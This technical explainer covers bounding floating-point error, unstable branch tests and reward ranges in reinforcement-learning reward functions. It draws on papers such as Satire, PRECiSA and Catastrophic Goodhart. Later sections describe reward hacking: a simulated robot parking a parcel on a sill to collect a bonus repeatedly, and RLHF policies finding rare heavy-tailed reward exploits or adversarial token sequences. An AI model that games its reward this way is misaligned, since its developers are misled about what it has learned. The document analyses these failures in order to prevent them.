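Darulova and Volkova use Daisy to bound the rounding error in a formula for the position of a robot arm, 0.5·sin(θ₁) + 2.5·sin(θ₁ + θ₂), with both angles between −3.14 and 3.14. The bound is 3.44 × 10^-15 in double precision and 1.85 × 10^-6 in single precision. A reward for moving a robot's hand to a target might contain a similar formula.

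### Maximising the whole error at once

Step-by-step propagation assumes the worst case at each operation, even if no single input causes all of these worst cases together. FPTaylor avoids this by writing the error of the whole program as one expression and maximising it over the inputs. Izycheva and Darulova explain the method. FPTaylor replaces every operation with the standard model, so that the program becomes a function R̃ of the inputs x and the unknown errors e₁, e₂ and so on. A Taylor expansion around zero error then gives

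|R_fl − R_real| ≤ u · max over x of (|∂R̃/∂e₁| + |∂R̃/∂e₂| + …) + M.

Each derivative measures how strongly one rounding error affects the result, and M is a proven limit on underflow and on all products of errors. For the final step of the delivery reward, the derivatives are q, q and 1 + q. The tool therefore maximises 1 + 3q and gets 2.5 or 31, depending on the inputs it has to allow. To ensure that its answer is never below the true maximum, the optimiser divides the box of inputs into smaller boxes and bounds the expression on each with interval arithmetic.

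The way an expression is written affects the bound computed for it. *SATIRE* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of x·x·x for x between −1 and 5. Multiplying intervals one after another gives [−25, 125], but treating the expression as a cube gives the correct range, [−1, 125]. The paper's tool, Satire, simplifies expressions before maximising them. On one benchmark from fluid simulation, the tool's bound is 5.0 × 10^-10, while FPTaylor's is 3.45 × 10^-5. The largest error found by testing was 3.27 × 10^-13, about 1,500 times smaller than Satire's bound. Testing can miss the worst input, so the bound may be closer to the true maximum error than this ratio suggests.

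Satire also handles much larger programs. FPTaylor repeats an operation's error term for every path from that operation to the result, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. When Das and colleagues tried FPTaylor on a heat-flow calculation with 442 operations, it took about eight hours to write out the expression, and its optimiser then could not handle it. Satire finished in about two seconds, because it works backwards from the result, adds up the effects of all paths, and includes each error term only once. In the newer paper, Tirpankar and colleagues report a bound of 1.86 × 10^-12 for multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices, which takes about 4.2 million operations. The analysis took 14 minutes. The limit of a few hundred operations that Kellison describes for most tools therefore doesn't apply to Satire.

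Satire can save more time by replacing part of a program with a single new variable that has a known range and error. This loses some relations between quantities, but the increase in the error bound can be small. On a Fourier transform of 4,096 points, it cut the analysis from 47 minutes to 74 seconds and raised the bound from 1.82 × 10^-12 to 2.02 × 10^-12.

Satire's bounds are not strictly sound, however, because it leaves out M. Das and colleagues defend the omission by reporting that they switched off this part of FPTaylor on its own benchmarks and got results identical to the last bit. Tirpankar and colleagues also argue, wrongly, that second-order error is about as small as the numbers affected by underflow. In single precision those numbers are below 1.2 × 10^-38, while u² is about 3.6 × 10^-15. The omitted terms are usually still tiny compared with the first-order error, so Satire's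 bounds are probably correct in most cases, but an engineer who needs a proof would have to bound M separately.

### Types that carry error

A programming language can also track rounding error through its types, which normally record what kind of value a function takes and returns. *Numerical Fuzz* (Kellison and Hsu, 2024) presents NumFuzz, a language in which a function's type also records how much the function magnifies input errors and how much rounding error it adds. Squaring a number roughly doubles a small relative error, since (1 + e)² ≈ 1 + 2e, and rounding the result adds u. If a program squares a number twice, the second squaring doubles the u from the first and adds its own, for a total of 2u + u = 3u. The type checker combines the bounds of a program's parts, so it needs no global optimisation.

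Types can also enforce accuracy. Kellison gives the example of a function that requires an exponential routine with relative error of at most 2.17 × 10^-19. If a programmer supplies one whose type guarantees only an error bound of 1.11 × 10^-16, the type checker rejects the program.

The delivery reward does not fit the relative measure that NumFuzz uses in its main application. That measure requires the exact and computed values to be nonzero and have the same sign, but the reward is zero when the robot makes no progress. The subtraction is also a problem, because a tiny relative change in d_prev can cause an arbitrarily large relative change in d_prev − d when the two distances are nearly equal.

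Kellison also developed Bean, a language for bounding backward error, which is how far the inputs would have to move for the exact formula to give the computed result. In these terms, the delivery bound means that on a step without the bonus, the computed reward is the exact reward for a starting distance that differs from the given one by a relative error of about 2u. For a parcel that starts 10 m away, this is about 2 × 10^-15 m, roughly the width of a proton.

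### Bounds that hold with high probability

A worst-case bound can be large because of inputs that almost never occur. In *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities*, Tao, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead compute a threshold that the error stays below with, say, 99% probability. The engineer must supply a probability distribution for each input, and the method assumes the inputs are independent.

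It begins with FPTaylor's first-order error, F(x), and finds a simpler function g(x) such that F(x) ≤ u·g(x). It then uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches the value a with probability at most m/a. Applied to the square of the error, this gives

P(F ≥ t) ≤ u² · E[g(x)²] / t².

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and solving for t gives the 99% threshold. The remaining terms are so small that the method simply adds a worst-case bound on them.

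The first worked example is x₁·x₂ + x₃ in single precision, with all three inputs uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The product is at most 1 and the sum at most 2, so the worst-case first-order error is 3u, or about 1.8 × 10^-7. The 99% threshold is 6.74 × 10^-7, nearly four times as large. This example uses a simplified version of the method. The full tool, ProbTaylor, uses higher powers and divides up the input ranges, and Tao and colleagues report thresholds significantly tighter than FPTaylor's when the inputs have moderately wide ranges. Their main benchmarks have between 1 and 31 operations.

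The assumed distribution of inputs may change during training, because training changes the policy. Suppose again that each episode of the delivery task starts where the last one ended, this time with d0 always at least 1 cm. Early in training, perhaps only 1% of steps belong to episodes that start within 10 cm of the door. In the other 99%, q is at most 5 and the error is at most 16u, so 16u is a valid 99% threshold. But if training produces a policy that starts every episode at 1 cm, as this reward encourages, q can reach 50 on any step with half a metre of progress, and the error can reach 151u. The 99% threshold then no longer applies, but the worst-case bound of 151u for all d0 ≥ 1 cm still holds. Both errors are too small to matter here, but the same change in distribution could occur in a program with larger errors.

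A probabilistic threshold can still give a guarantee after some changes in the policy. If training makes no set of inputs more than k times as likely as the engineer assumed, the chance of exceeding a 99% threshold is at most k%. The threshold also holds if its randomness comes only from inputs that the policy cannot influence, such as a starting position that the simulator draws at random. The independence assumption, however, fails for d_prev and d under every policy because they never differ by more than 0.5, so the engineer would have to describe the inputs in another way.

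### Loops, library calls and the order of operations

Satire handles a loop by writing out a fixed number of iterations as one long program, so its bound covers only that many iterations. The bounds can also become too large to be useful. Tirpankar and colleagues analysed 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way of solving linear equations, in single precision. For one quantity that sets the search direction, their estimated bound on the relative error was already 1.08 after the first iteration, and a relative error above 1 means that even the sign could be wrong.

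If code calls library functions such as sine and exponential, the error bound depends on an assumption about their accuracy. Daisy assumes a slightly larger error for them than for basic arithmetic, and Satire lets the user set the error for each function. If the installed library is less accurate than assumed, the bound may not hold. ProbTaylor requires the user to replace these functions with polynomials.

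Each bound also holds for one particular order of operations. For a sum of 1,024 numbers, Satire's bound is 2.91 × 10^-11 if the program adds them one after another, but only 5.68 × 10^-13 if it adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on. When the program adds them one after another, each addition can introduce an error of up to u times the running total, which keeps growing. Adding in pairs puts each number through only ten additions. For numbers of similar size, the first bound should be about 1,024/(2 × 10), or 51, times the second, which matches the reported bounds. Parallel hardware may change the order, so a bound for the order in the source code may not apply to the sum the hardware computes.

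Compiler options can change the operations a program performs. GCC's `-ffast-math`, for example, allows the compiler to replace division by d0 with multiplication by 1/d0. This adds a rounding, which raises the delivery bound from 2.5u to 3u. The increase is tiny, but the proof of the 2.5u bound does not apply to the changed operations.

### Errors outside the comparison

Any mistake in the program's formula appears in both R_real and R_fl. If the programmer had typed d − d_prev instead of d_prev − d, the robot would earn reward for pushing the parcel away from the door, but the bound of 2.5u would still hold.

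The exact and rounded calculations also use the same inputs. Suppose the parcel keeps sliding after a push, starting at 1 m/s, and friction reduces its speed by 2 m/s every second. By the laws of motion, it should stop after 0.25 m. A simple simulator might advance time in steps of 0.1 s and keep the speed constant within each step. The parcel then moves 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 m, or 0.30 m in total. If it starts 1 m from the door and slides towards it, the robot earns 0.30 for the slide before discounting, when it should earn 0.25.

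The difference of 0.05 is truncation error, which comes from replacing continuous motion with finite steps. It is about 180 trillion times the roundoff bound and would remain even if the computer did every calculation exactly. Steps of 0.01 s would reduce it to 0.005 but require more operations, each of which could introduce rounding error. The roundoff bound excludes truncation error because R_fl and R_real both use the simulator's distances as inputs. A later section describes simulated creatures that learned to exploit errors of this kind.

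A bound can include truncation error if the specification describes the exact quantity. For the robot arm, Darulova and Volkova replaced the library's sine function with faster polynomials but kept the true sine in the specification, so their bound of 2.09 × 10^-14 covers both rounding and the polynomials' inaccuracy. To do the same for the sliding parcel, the engineer would have to define R_real by the exact laws of motion and bound the simulator's error against them. The analysis of the three-operation reward function does not do this.

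Sensor error is easier to add because the first-order formula that Satire uses has a term for input errors, which multiplies each error by the derivative of the result with respect to that input. Suppose each of the three distances on a real robot could be wrong by 1 mm. The derivatives of the progress term are at most 1 in size for d_prev and d, and at most 0.5 for d0, so the reward could be wrong by about 0.0025. This is about nine trillion times the roundoff bound, and it doesn't include the case where a 1 mm error decides whether the robot receives the bonus.

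## What happens when rounding changes which branch the code takes?

The delivery bound of 2.5u assumes that the code and the exact formula give the same answer for whether the parcel is within 5 cm of the door. Reward functions contain many such tests, such as whether the robot has reached its goal, hit an obstacle or run out of time. A test is unstable if its result can differ between floating-point and exact arithmetic.

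Time limits are a common case. If a simulator advances its clock by 0.1 s per step in double precision, the clock reads 0.9999999999999999 after ten steps. Code that ends the episode when the clock reaches 1 therefore runs for eleven steps, while the exact formula gives ten.

A bound for straight-line code does not cover this. Its derivation writes the computed result as the exact expression with a small error factor at each operation, so both results must come from the same expression. If the code takes one branch and the formula the other, then

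|R_fl(x) − R_real(x)| ≤ (rounding error in the code's branch) + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|,

where f₁ and f₂ are the exact expressions in the two branches. The first term shrinks as precision increases. The second is the gap between two different formulas, and it can be any size.

### The delivery reward at 5 cm

The comparison `d <= 0.05` is exact, but the constant in it has already been rounded. As the first section showed, the double nearest to 0.05 is about 2.8 × 10^-18 too large. When d equals this double, the comparison is true and the code gives the bonus. In exact arithmetic, the formula gives no bonus because d is slightly more than 0.05. The next smaller double is below 0.05, so the code and the formula both give the bonus there.

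The table lists all four combinations, with d0 at least 1 and at most half a metre of progress.

| Exact formula | Code | Values of d | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bonus | bonus | every double below 0.05 | 2.5u |
| no bonus | no bonus | every double above the stored constant | u |
| no bonus | bonus | the stored constant itself | about 1 |
| bonus | no bonus | none | none |

The true maximum deviation is therefore about 1, roughly 3.6 × 10^15 times the straight-line bound, and a single value of d causes it.

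Random testing would almost certainly miss that value. Floating-point debuggers would need to be given it, because they run a program on chosen inputs and estimate its rounding error along the way. According to *Accurate Residues for Floating-Point Debugging* (2026), such debuggers typically follow the branch the code took and report where the exact calculation might have gone the other way.

### Bounding the jump

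*A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi, 2012) describes two ways a line-by-line analyser can handle an "if". It can assume that rounding never changes the branch, which is often unrealistic, or merge the results of both branches, which often gives a very loose bound. If an analyser merged the delivery reward's branches without checking which inputs can reach the wrong one, its error bound would have to cover a missing or unearned bonus at every distance from 0 to 10 m.

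A tighter method, by Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, works out which inputs can make the test unstable and measures the jump only there. Their first example sets y to x + 2 if x ≤ 2, and to x otherwise. The exact x lies between 1 and 3, and the stored x is too large by a small amount, which is written here as h. The analysis has three steps:

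1. The exact calculation takes the first branch when x ≤ 2.
2. The code takes the second branch when x + h > 2.
3. Both conditions hold when 2 − h < x ≤ 2, and there the two exact results differ by x − (x + 2) = −2.

The opposite disagreement would need x > 2 and x + h ≤ 2, which is impossible. The analyser therefore adds a separate error term of −2 that applies only to that narrow interval. Goubault and Putot call this the discontinuity error. The same steps applied to the delivery reward give the interval 0.05 < d ≤ 0.05 + 2.8 × 10^-18 and a discontinuity error of 1.

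Many unstable tests cause no jump. Goubault and Putot give an example that computes the distance between two numbers as y − x if x < y and as x − y otherwise. If each input may be wrong by h, the code can take the wrong branch only when x and y are within 2h of each other. The two formulas then differ by at most 4h, so a small input error adds only a small extra error. The same is true of `max(0, d_prev - d)` in the delivery reward. Sensor noise can make a parcel that moved slightly backward appear to have moved slightly forward, but the reward for such a small movement is close to zero.

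Before this work, Goubault and Putot's analyser, Fluctuat, issued a warning at an unstable test but then computed its error bound as if the test were stable. They show the effect on a square-root routine from industrial code, which uses one polynomial for inputs below 2 and another from 2 upwards. At 2 the polynomials give about 1.4375 and 1.4142, a jump of 0.0233. With input errors of up to 0.001, the old analysis gave a maximum error of about 0.0005, which is too small. The new analysis gives about 0.039, nearly all of it from the discontinuity. This bound is sound, but two-thirds larger than the jump at 2.

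The method also requires more computation, because the analyser has to solve constraints that link several variables. It is less precise on non-linear code. In the first example, the program also computes x·x in both branches, so that result has no jump, but the basic analysis approximates the two copies separately and cannot rule out a jump of about 0.25. Goubault and Putot had to add a finer approximation close to the threshold to show that the result is continuous.

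An unstable test in a loop can prevent the loop from stopping. One example program repeatedly improves an estimate of a square root until two successive estimates are close enough. Fluctuat proves that in exact arithmetic the loop always stops after six iterations for inputs between 16 and 16.002. In single precision, it never stops for some of those inputs. A reward function that contained such a loop could hang during training, even though its formula is correct and no operation raises an exception.

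### Stable and unstable cases

PRECiSA is a NASA tool that bounds rounding error and produces a proof certificate for each bound. It handles branches by listing cases, much as the table above does. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of this scheme. Each case pairs a path through the exact program with a path through the floating-point program. It records the conditions under which both occur, the two results, and whether the paths match.

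The number of cases can grow quickly. A reward function with ten independent tests in a row has 1,024 paths and over a million pairs of paths. By default, PRECiSA merges the unstable cases and reports one error bound for all of them. It also has an option to assume that every test is stable, which can make the analysis unsound, according to NASA's documentation. An engineer reading a roundoff bound therefore needs to know which options produced it.

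The bound also depends on how we interpret the constant in the formula. Titolo and colleagues give each constant the exact value of the stored number. The delivery formula's threshold is then 0.05000000000000000277…, the test is always stable for double-precision inputs, and the maximum deviation is again at most 2.5u. If the specification instead sets the threshold at exactly 1/20, the maximum deviation is about 1. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the robot receives the same rewards under either one.

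### Returning a warning

Titolo and colleagues change the program so that it never silently takes the wrong branch. If ε is a proven bound on the error of the tested expression, their transformation replaces a test such as `expr <= 0` with two stricter ones. The program takes the first branch only if `expr <= -ε`, takes the second only if `expr > ε`, and otherwise returns a warning. They proved with the proof checker PVS that whenever the program returns a result other than a warning, the exact calculation would have taken the same branch.

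The transformation works on comparisons with zero, so the delivery test has to become `d - 0.05 <= 0`. With d between 0 and 10, the error of this subtraction, including the error in the constant, is at most about 1.11 × 10^-15:

```python
EPS = 1.11e-15

def reward(d_prev, d, d0):
    r = max(0.0, d_prev - d) / d0
    if d - 0.05 <= -EPS:
        return r + 1.0    # the episode ends here
    elif d - 0.05 > EPS:
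        return r
    else:
        return WARNING
```

This version returns a warning for 319 values of d, but only one is a real disagreement. The other 318 warnings are false because EPS has to cover subtractions with results near 10, whereas the subtraction is exact close to 0.05. If the engineer repeated the analysis only for d between 0 and 0.1, EPS would fall to about 8.3 × 10^-18 and three values would trigger a warning.

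False warnings made up a smaller share of warnings in Titolo and colleagues' own case study, a NASA routine that checks whether a drone is inside a permitted area. For randomly scattered points, the original and transformed programs gave the same answers. For points very close to the boundary, the transformed program always returned a warning, and the share of false warnings approached half as the points got closer to the boundary.

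Another drawback is that the transformed program sometimes can no longer return all of the original's answers. One function from an aircraft collision-avoidance algorithm returns 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether an expression is positive, negative or zero. With ε at about 6.5 × 10^-12, the transformed program would return 0 only if the expression were both at least ε and at most −ε, which is impossible, so it never returns 0. The 2018 method also could not handle loops, function calls or general comparisons between two expressions, and the engineer had to obtain ε separately. A later tool, called ReFlow on NASA's *PRECiSA* page, generates C code from a formula in real arithmetic and gets the error bounds from PRECiSA automatically.

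A warning also doesn't give the training algorithm the number it needs. Substituting the reward without the bonus makes the code disagree with the formula just below 5 cm, while including the bonus makes it disagree just above 5 cm. The programmer can avoid both problems by discarding the step, which would almost never be necessary.

A simpler repair for this particular test is to write `d < 0.05` in the code and leave the formula as d ≤ 0.05. The code then gives the bonus for every double below the stored constant, and those are exactly the doubles for which the formula gives it. This one-character change reduces the maximum deviation from 1 to at most 2.8 × 10^-16.

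### How far the input would have to move

That repair is hardly worth making. The original code differs from the formula only in placing the threshold 2.8 × 10^-18 m further from the door, about one six-hundredth of the width of a proton. The difference wouldn't matter to a designer who chose 5 cm as a reasonable distance for a delivered parcel. If anything, the code is closer to what the designer intended, since a simulator output of 0.05 most likely represents 5 cm.

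The backward error expresses this better than the forward error, which is the deviation itself. The backward error is how far the input would have to change for the exact formula to give the code's result.

When d equals the stored constant, the forward error is about 1. To find the backward error, we move d by 2.8 × 10^-18 m, to exactly 0.05, where the formula also gives the bonus. The remaining difference comes from ordinary rounding, and moving d_prev by at most about 1.2 × 10^-15 m removes it. The code therefore returned the exact reward for a parcel in almost the same place.

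Kellison explains that a small backward error implies a small forward error only if the exact function is robust to small changes in its input. The delivery formula is not robust at 5 cm, because moving the parcel across the threshold, however slightly, changes the reward by 1. The designer chose that jump, and it would exist even without rounding error.

Some programs have no backward error bound. If the reward were a constant 0.1 on every step, the code would return 0.1000000000000000055…, while the formula would give exactly 0.1 for every input. In other programs, the backward error can be large. Titolo and colleagues warn that numerical errors can make a program wrongly classify a point as inside or outside an area, even when the point is far from the boundary. Moving the point slightly would not make that answer correct, so a reward for staying inside a permitted area could be seriously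 wrong.

### Deviation and harm

The maximum deviation can rank programs in the wrong order. The half-precision number nearest to 0.05 is about 0.049988, so no half-precision input can fall between the two, and the test is stable. The maximum deviation is then 0.0012, compared with about 1 in double precision. Yet half precision is by far the worse format for this reward, because it cannot reliably register a push of a few millimetres at 10 m.

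The maximum deviation also doesn't distinguish a negligible shift in the threshold from one that might matter. If a real robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 1 mm, the test is unstable for every parcel between 4.9 and 5.1 cm from the door. The maximum deviation is still about 1, although the affected interval is now 2 mm wide instead of a single double-precision number.

A tiny shift can also do serious harm, especially when two calculations have to agree. The collision-avoidance function above helps choose which way an aircraft turns. With implicit coordination, two aircraft apply the same rule and so choose compatible turns without consulting each other. Titolo, Moscato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Automatic Generation of Guard-Stable Floating-Point Code* that unstable tests can break this coordination.

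The delivery task has a similar weakness if separate pieces of code award the bonus and end the episode. Programmers often compare squared distances to avoid computing a square root, so the simulator might end the episode when `d * d <= 0.0025`. In exact arithmetic this is equivalent to d ≤ 0.05. In double precision, 0.05 × 0.05 gives 0.0025000000000000005, which is greater than the stored 0.0025. A parcel whose distance is exactly the stored 0.05 therefore triggers the bonus without ending the episode.

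This would matter if the simulated doorway had a raised sill that held the parcel at exactly that distance until the robot pushed it over. Starting from 10 m, a robot would earn a discounted return of about 1.7 by pushing the parcel straight over the sill, but about 83.5 by leaving it on the sill and collecting the bonus at every step, so training would favour leaving it there. If the constant is taken to be its stored value, the reward function's roundoff bound would still be 2.5u.

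Each of the two tests has a tiny backward error on its own. The reward code behaves as if the parcel were at 5 cm, and the simulator behaves as if it were slightly further away, but no single position is consistent with both results. Kellison notes that backward error bounds on the parts of a program do not generally give one for the whole program. The programmer can avoid the problem here by computing the test once and using the result both to award the bonus and to end the episode.

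## What does a bound on the range of the reward establish?

A range bound is a proven interval [a, b] that contains R_fl(x) for every input x in X. It limits the size of the reward, which a small rounding error does not, because the code that divides by d0 + 10^-8 can accurately compute a reward of 50 million.

### From one reward to the whole return

For d0 in [1, 10], the interval analysis that proved exception-freedom also bounds the reward to [0, 10] without the bonus and [1, 11] with it, which gives an overall bound of [0, 11]. If the engineer adds the relation |d_prev − d| ≤ 0.5, the progress term is at most 0.5 and the overall bound shrinks to [0, 1.5].

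A robot can earn 1.5 by pushing a parcel from 1 m to 0.5 m and then to the door. Rounding cannot raise the reward above 1.5, because 0.5 and 1.5 are floating-point numbers and rounding to nearest never moves a result past a floating-point number. In general, an engineer who knows only the range of R_real has to widen it by ε on each side to get a range for R_fl.

A bound on each reward gives a bound on the return. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, then

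|G| ≤ R_max · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the return is at most 1,100 for the range [0, 11] and at most 150 for [0, 1.5]. These bounds hold for every policy that keeps the inputs within the assumptions. Without discounting, the range bounds the return only if the episode length is limited.

The bound of 150 is still loose, because reaching it would require a reward of 1.5 on every step forever, and the bonus ends the episode. A robot that never collects the bonus earns at most 0.5 per step, for a return of at most 50, and collecting the bonus earlier only lowers that limit. Prompt delivery from 10 m has a return of 1.737. The limit of 50 therefore doesn't rule out policies that earn more than this by collecting modest rewards repeatedly, and a later section works through one.

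### What the bound rules out

Suppose a training method averages the returns of 1,000 episodes before each update, and most returns are near 1.7. A single spurious reward of 50 million raises the average by about 50,000, and the episode containing it then determines almost all of the update. If rewards are in [0, 1.5], changing one episode can move the average by at most 0.15.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason to bound rewards. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward that another network has learned from people's judgments. Many RLHF methods also train a critic, a network that predicts the return. Large rewards make returns vary more and so harder to predict, and the critic's errors cause excessively large changes to the policy. A quantity confined to an interval of width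 w has a variance of at most w²/4, so a range bound limits this variation. For delivery returns between 0 and 150, the variance is at most 5,625 and the standard deviation at most 75.

These bounds do not determine which policy earns more. For example, the reward 1.5 − R, where R is the delivery reward, also has range [0, 1.5] and returns bounded by 150. Under this reward, a robot that stands still forever gets 150, delivery at half speed from 10 m gets about 48, and prompt delivery gets about 26. This reverses the original order, although the range proof is equally valid for both rewards.

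### Heavy-tailed error

A theorem about RLHF gives a better argument for range bounds. RLHF usually starts from a base policy, an already trained language model, and penalises the new policy for moving away from it. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the new policy's distribution over outputs and Q the base policy's. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the base policy rarely produces. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence. Designers hope that a policy close to the base will not find the places where the learned reward is badly wrong.

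Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this hope can fail. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of a response (the intended reward) and X is the error. The result depends on whether the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for any c > 0 as t grows.

If the reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, then some policy has an expected reward above any chosen target and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. The expected reward rises by roughly c or more, since a fraction c/t of responses now earns at least t each. The cost in KL divergence is about

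(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero as t rises. The table gives the cost of raising the expected reward by at least about 10 for one heavy tail and one light tail.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL cost if P(U > t) = t^-3 | KL cost if P(U > t) = e^-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
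| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time and very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score.

V must have a light tail for usefulness to stay flat as well, because the average of a light-tailed quantity can hardly change when the KL divergence is tiny. So when error is heavy-tailed and usefulness is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof does not require X and V to be independent. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

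The corresponding positive result for light tails does require independence. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's expected usefulness grows without limit as β approaches zero. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(X/β) · e^(V/β). Because X and V are independent, the second factor shifts probability toward useful responses regardless of the first.

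Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate independence, and they give an example of what can then go wrong. Usefulness follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is zero for responses with V outside [−1, 1], and normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for the others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of usefulness. But if an optimiser keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them come from the group with V between −1 and 1. Their average usefulness approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among these responses a higher V makes it easier to pass the threshold.)

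### What a range bound adds to this result

Bounding the range of the reward removes the heavy tail and therefore prevents this failure, as Kwa and colleagues note. The bound has to apply to each individual reward. If the designer passes only the average reward through a bounded function, a policy can still reach that function's maximum with a few enormous scores and almost no KL divergence.

The size of the interval matters as well. Every finite double-precision reward lies within about 1.8 × 10^308 of zero, so exception-freedom alone rules out a heavy tail in the technical sense, but a bound that large has no practical value. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a limit on the gain in expected reward that grows with the square root of the KL divergence, for rewards with sufficiently light tails. For a reward confined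 to an interval of width w, the limit is w · √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.02, expected reward can therefore rise by at most 0.15 for a reward in [0, 1.5] and by at most 1.1 for one in [0, 11].

These are limits on R_fl, and a policy's whole gain in R_fl can come from useless behaviour. Suppose a reward in [0, 1.5] gives 1 to a useful response and 1.5 to a useless one, and the base policy produces the useless one 1% of the time. The optimal policy produces it about 1.6% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.1, and 99.6% with β = 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the loss from training on an imperfect reward instead of the ideal one grows as the reward error grows and as the penalty weakens.

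A bound on R_fl also does not necessarily bound the error, R_fl − R_int, because R_int may have no lower limit. If R_fl lies in [0, 1.5] and R_int in [−2, 2], the error lies in [−2, 3.5]. But if a robot pushing at full speed occasionally knocks over a shelf, which the designer would score at −1,000, and the delivery reward still gives 0.05 for the step, the error is 1,000.05. Applied to losses instead of rewards, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that if such losses have a heavy tail, a policy can be extremely close to the base policy and still do arbitrarily large expected harm. A bounded reward gives the robot no huge incentive to cause such harm, but it also cannot penalize the harm in proportion to its size.

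To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences generated by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. Using the best result 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

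In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but their order stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty and judged it with a stronger reward model. The training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs, prevented the collapse.

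In a second experiment, the policy searched for token sequences that exploit a reward model. Zhang and colleagues did not alter the scores, and they found a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty. Scores on ordinary text may therefore understate the tail encountered in training. A proven range bound, however, covers every input in X, including those that only an optimiser would find.

### Clipping

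If a reward function has no useful range bound, the programmer can impose one by clipping, which replaces any reward above a cap with the cap itself. This makes the bound trivial to prove, but it changes the reward formula. For example, clipping the delivery reward at 1 reduces the reward for a final step from 1.5 to 1, so the robot earns nothing for its progress on that step.

This changes which behaviour is best. Suppose the parcel starts 1 m from the door. One robot pushes it to the door in two full steps. Another stops it 6 cm away, just outside the bonus distance, and pushes it the rest of the way on a third step.

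| Behaviour | Rewards before clipping | Return | Return with clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two full pushes | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.985 | 1.490 |
| a stop at 6 cm, then a third push | 0.5, 0.44, 1.06 | 1.975 | 1.916 |

The original reward slightly favours the faster delivery, while the clipped one clearly favours stopping short. Dividing the original reward by 1.5 would also bring it into [0, 1], without changing how it ranks policies. Clipping can also hide faults, since it turns the infinite reward from a zero starting distance into 1, the highest reward available.

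Clipping became common through work on Atari games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. The paper acknowledges that the agent then cannot tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), eating a ghost is then worth no more than eating a pellet. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) describes a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes every policy that hits at least one pin optimal.

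An alternative to clipping is to leave the rewards unchanged and rescale the targets the network learns to predict. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* introduces a method for doing this, Pop-Art, and compares it with clipping on 57 games. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of them. Its average improvement was 34%, but the median was only 0.4%. Performance on some games was worse with unclipped rewards, so the objective that clipping produces is sometimes easier to learn.

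Some tasks need rewards that can take large values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped.

### Bounded rewards for language models

Fu and colleagues tested several ways of bounding a learned reward. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts a reference response's score from the new response's score and applies the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples. A second model, acting as judge, compared Gemma's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the judge preferred the new answers, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no improvement.

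| Reward used in training | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| original score | none | 0.1% |
| clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | move during training | 0.0% |
| logarithm of a sigmoid | upper limit only | 47.6% |
| rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

The clipped version may have failed because its limits rise with the average reward, so they never hold the reward below a fixed level. Averaging the weights of five reward models is another remedy, and it reached 60.7% without bounding their output.

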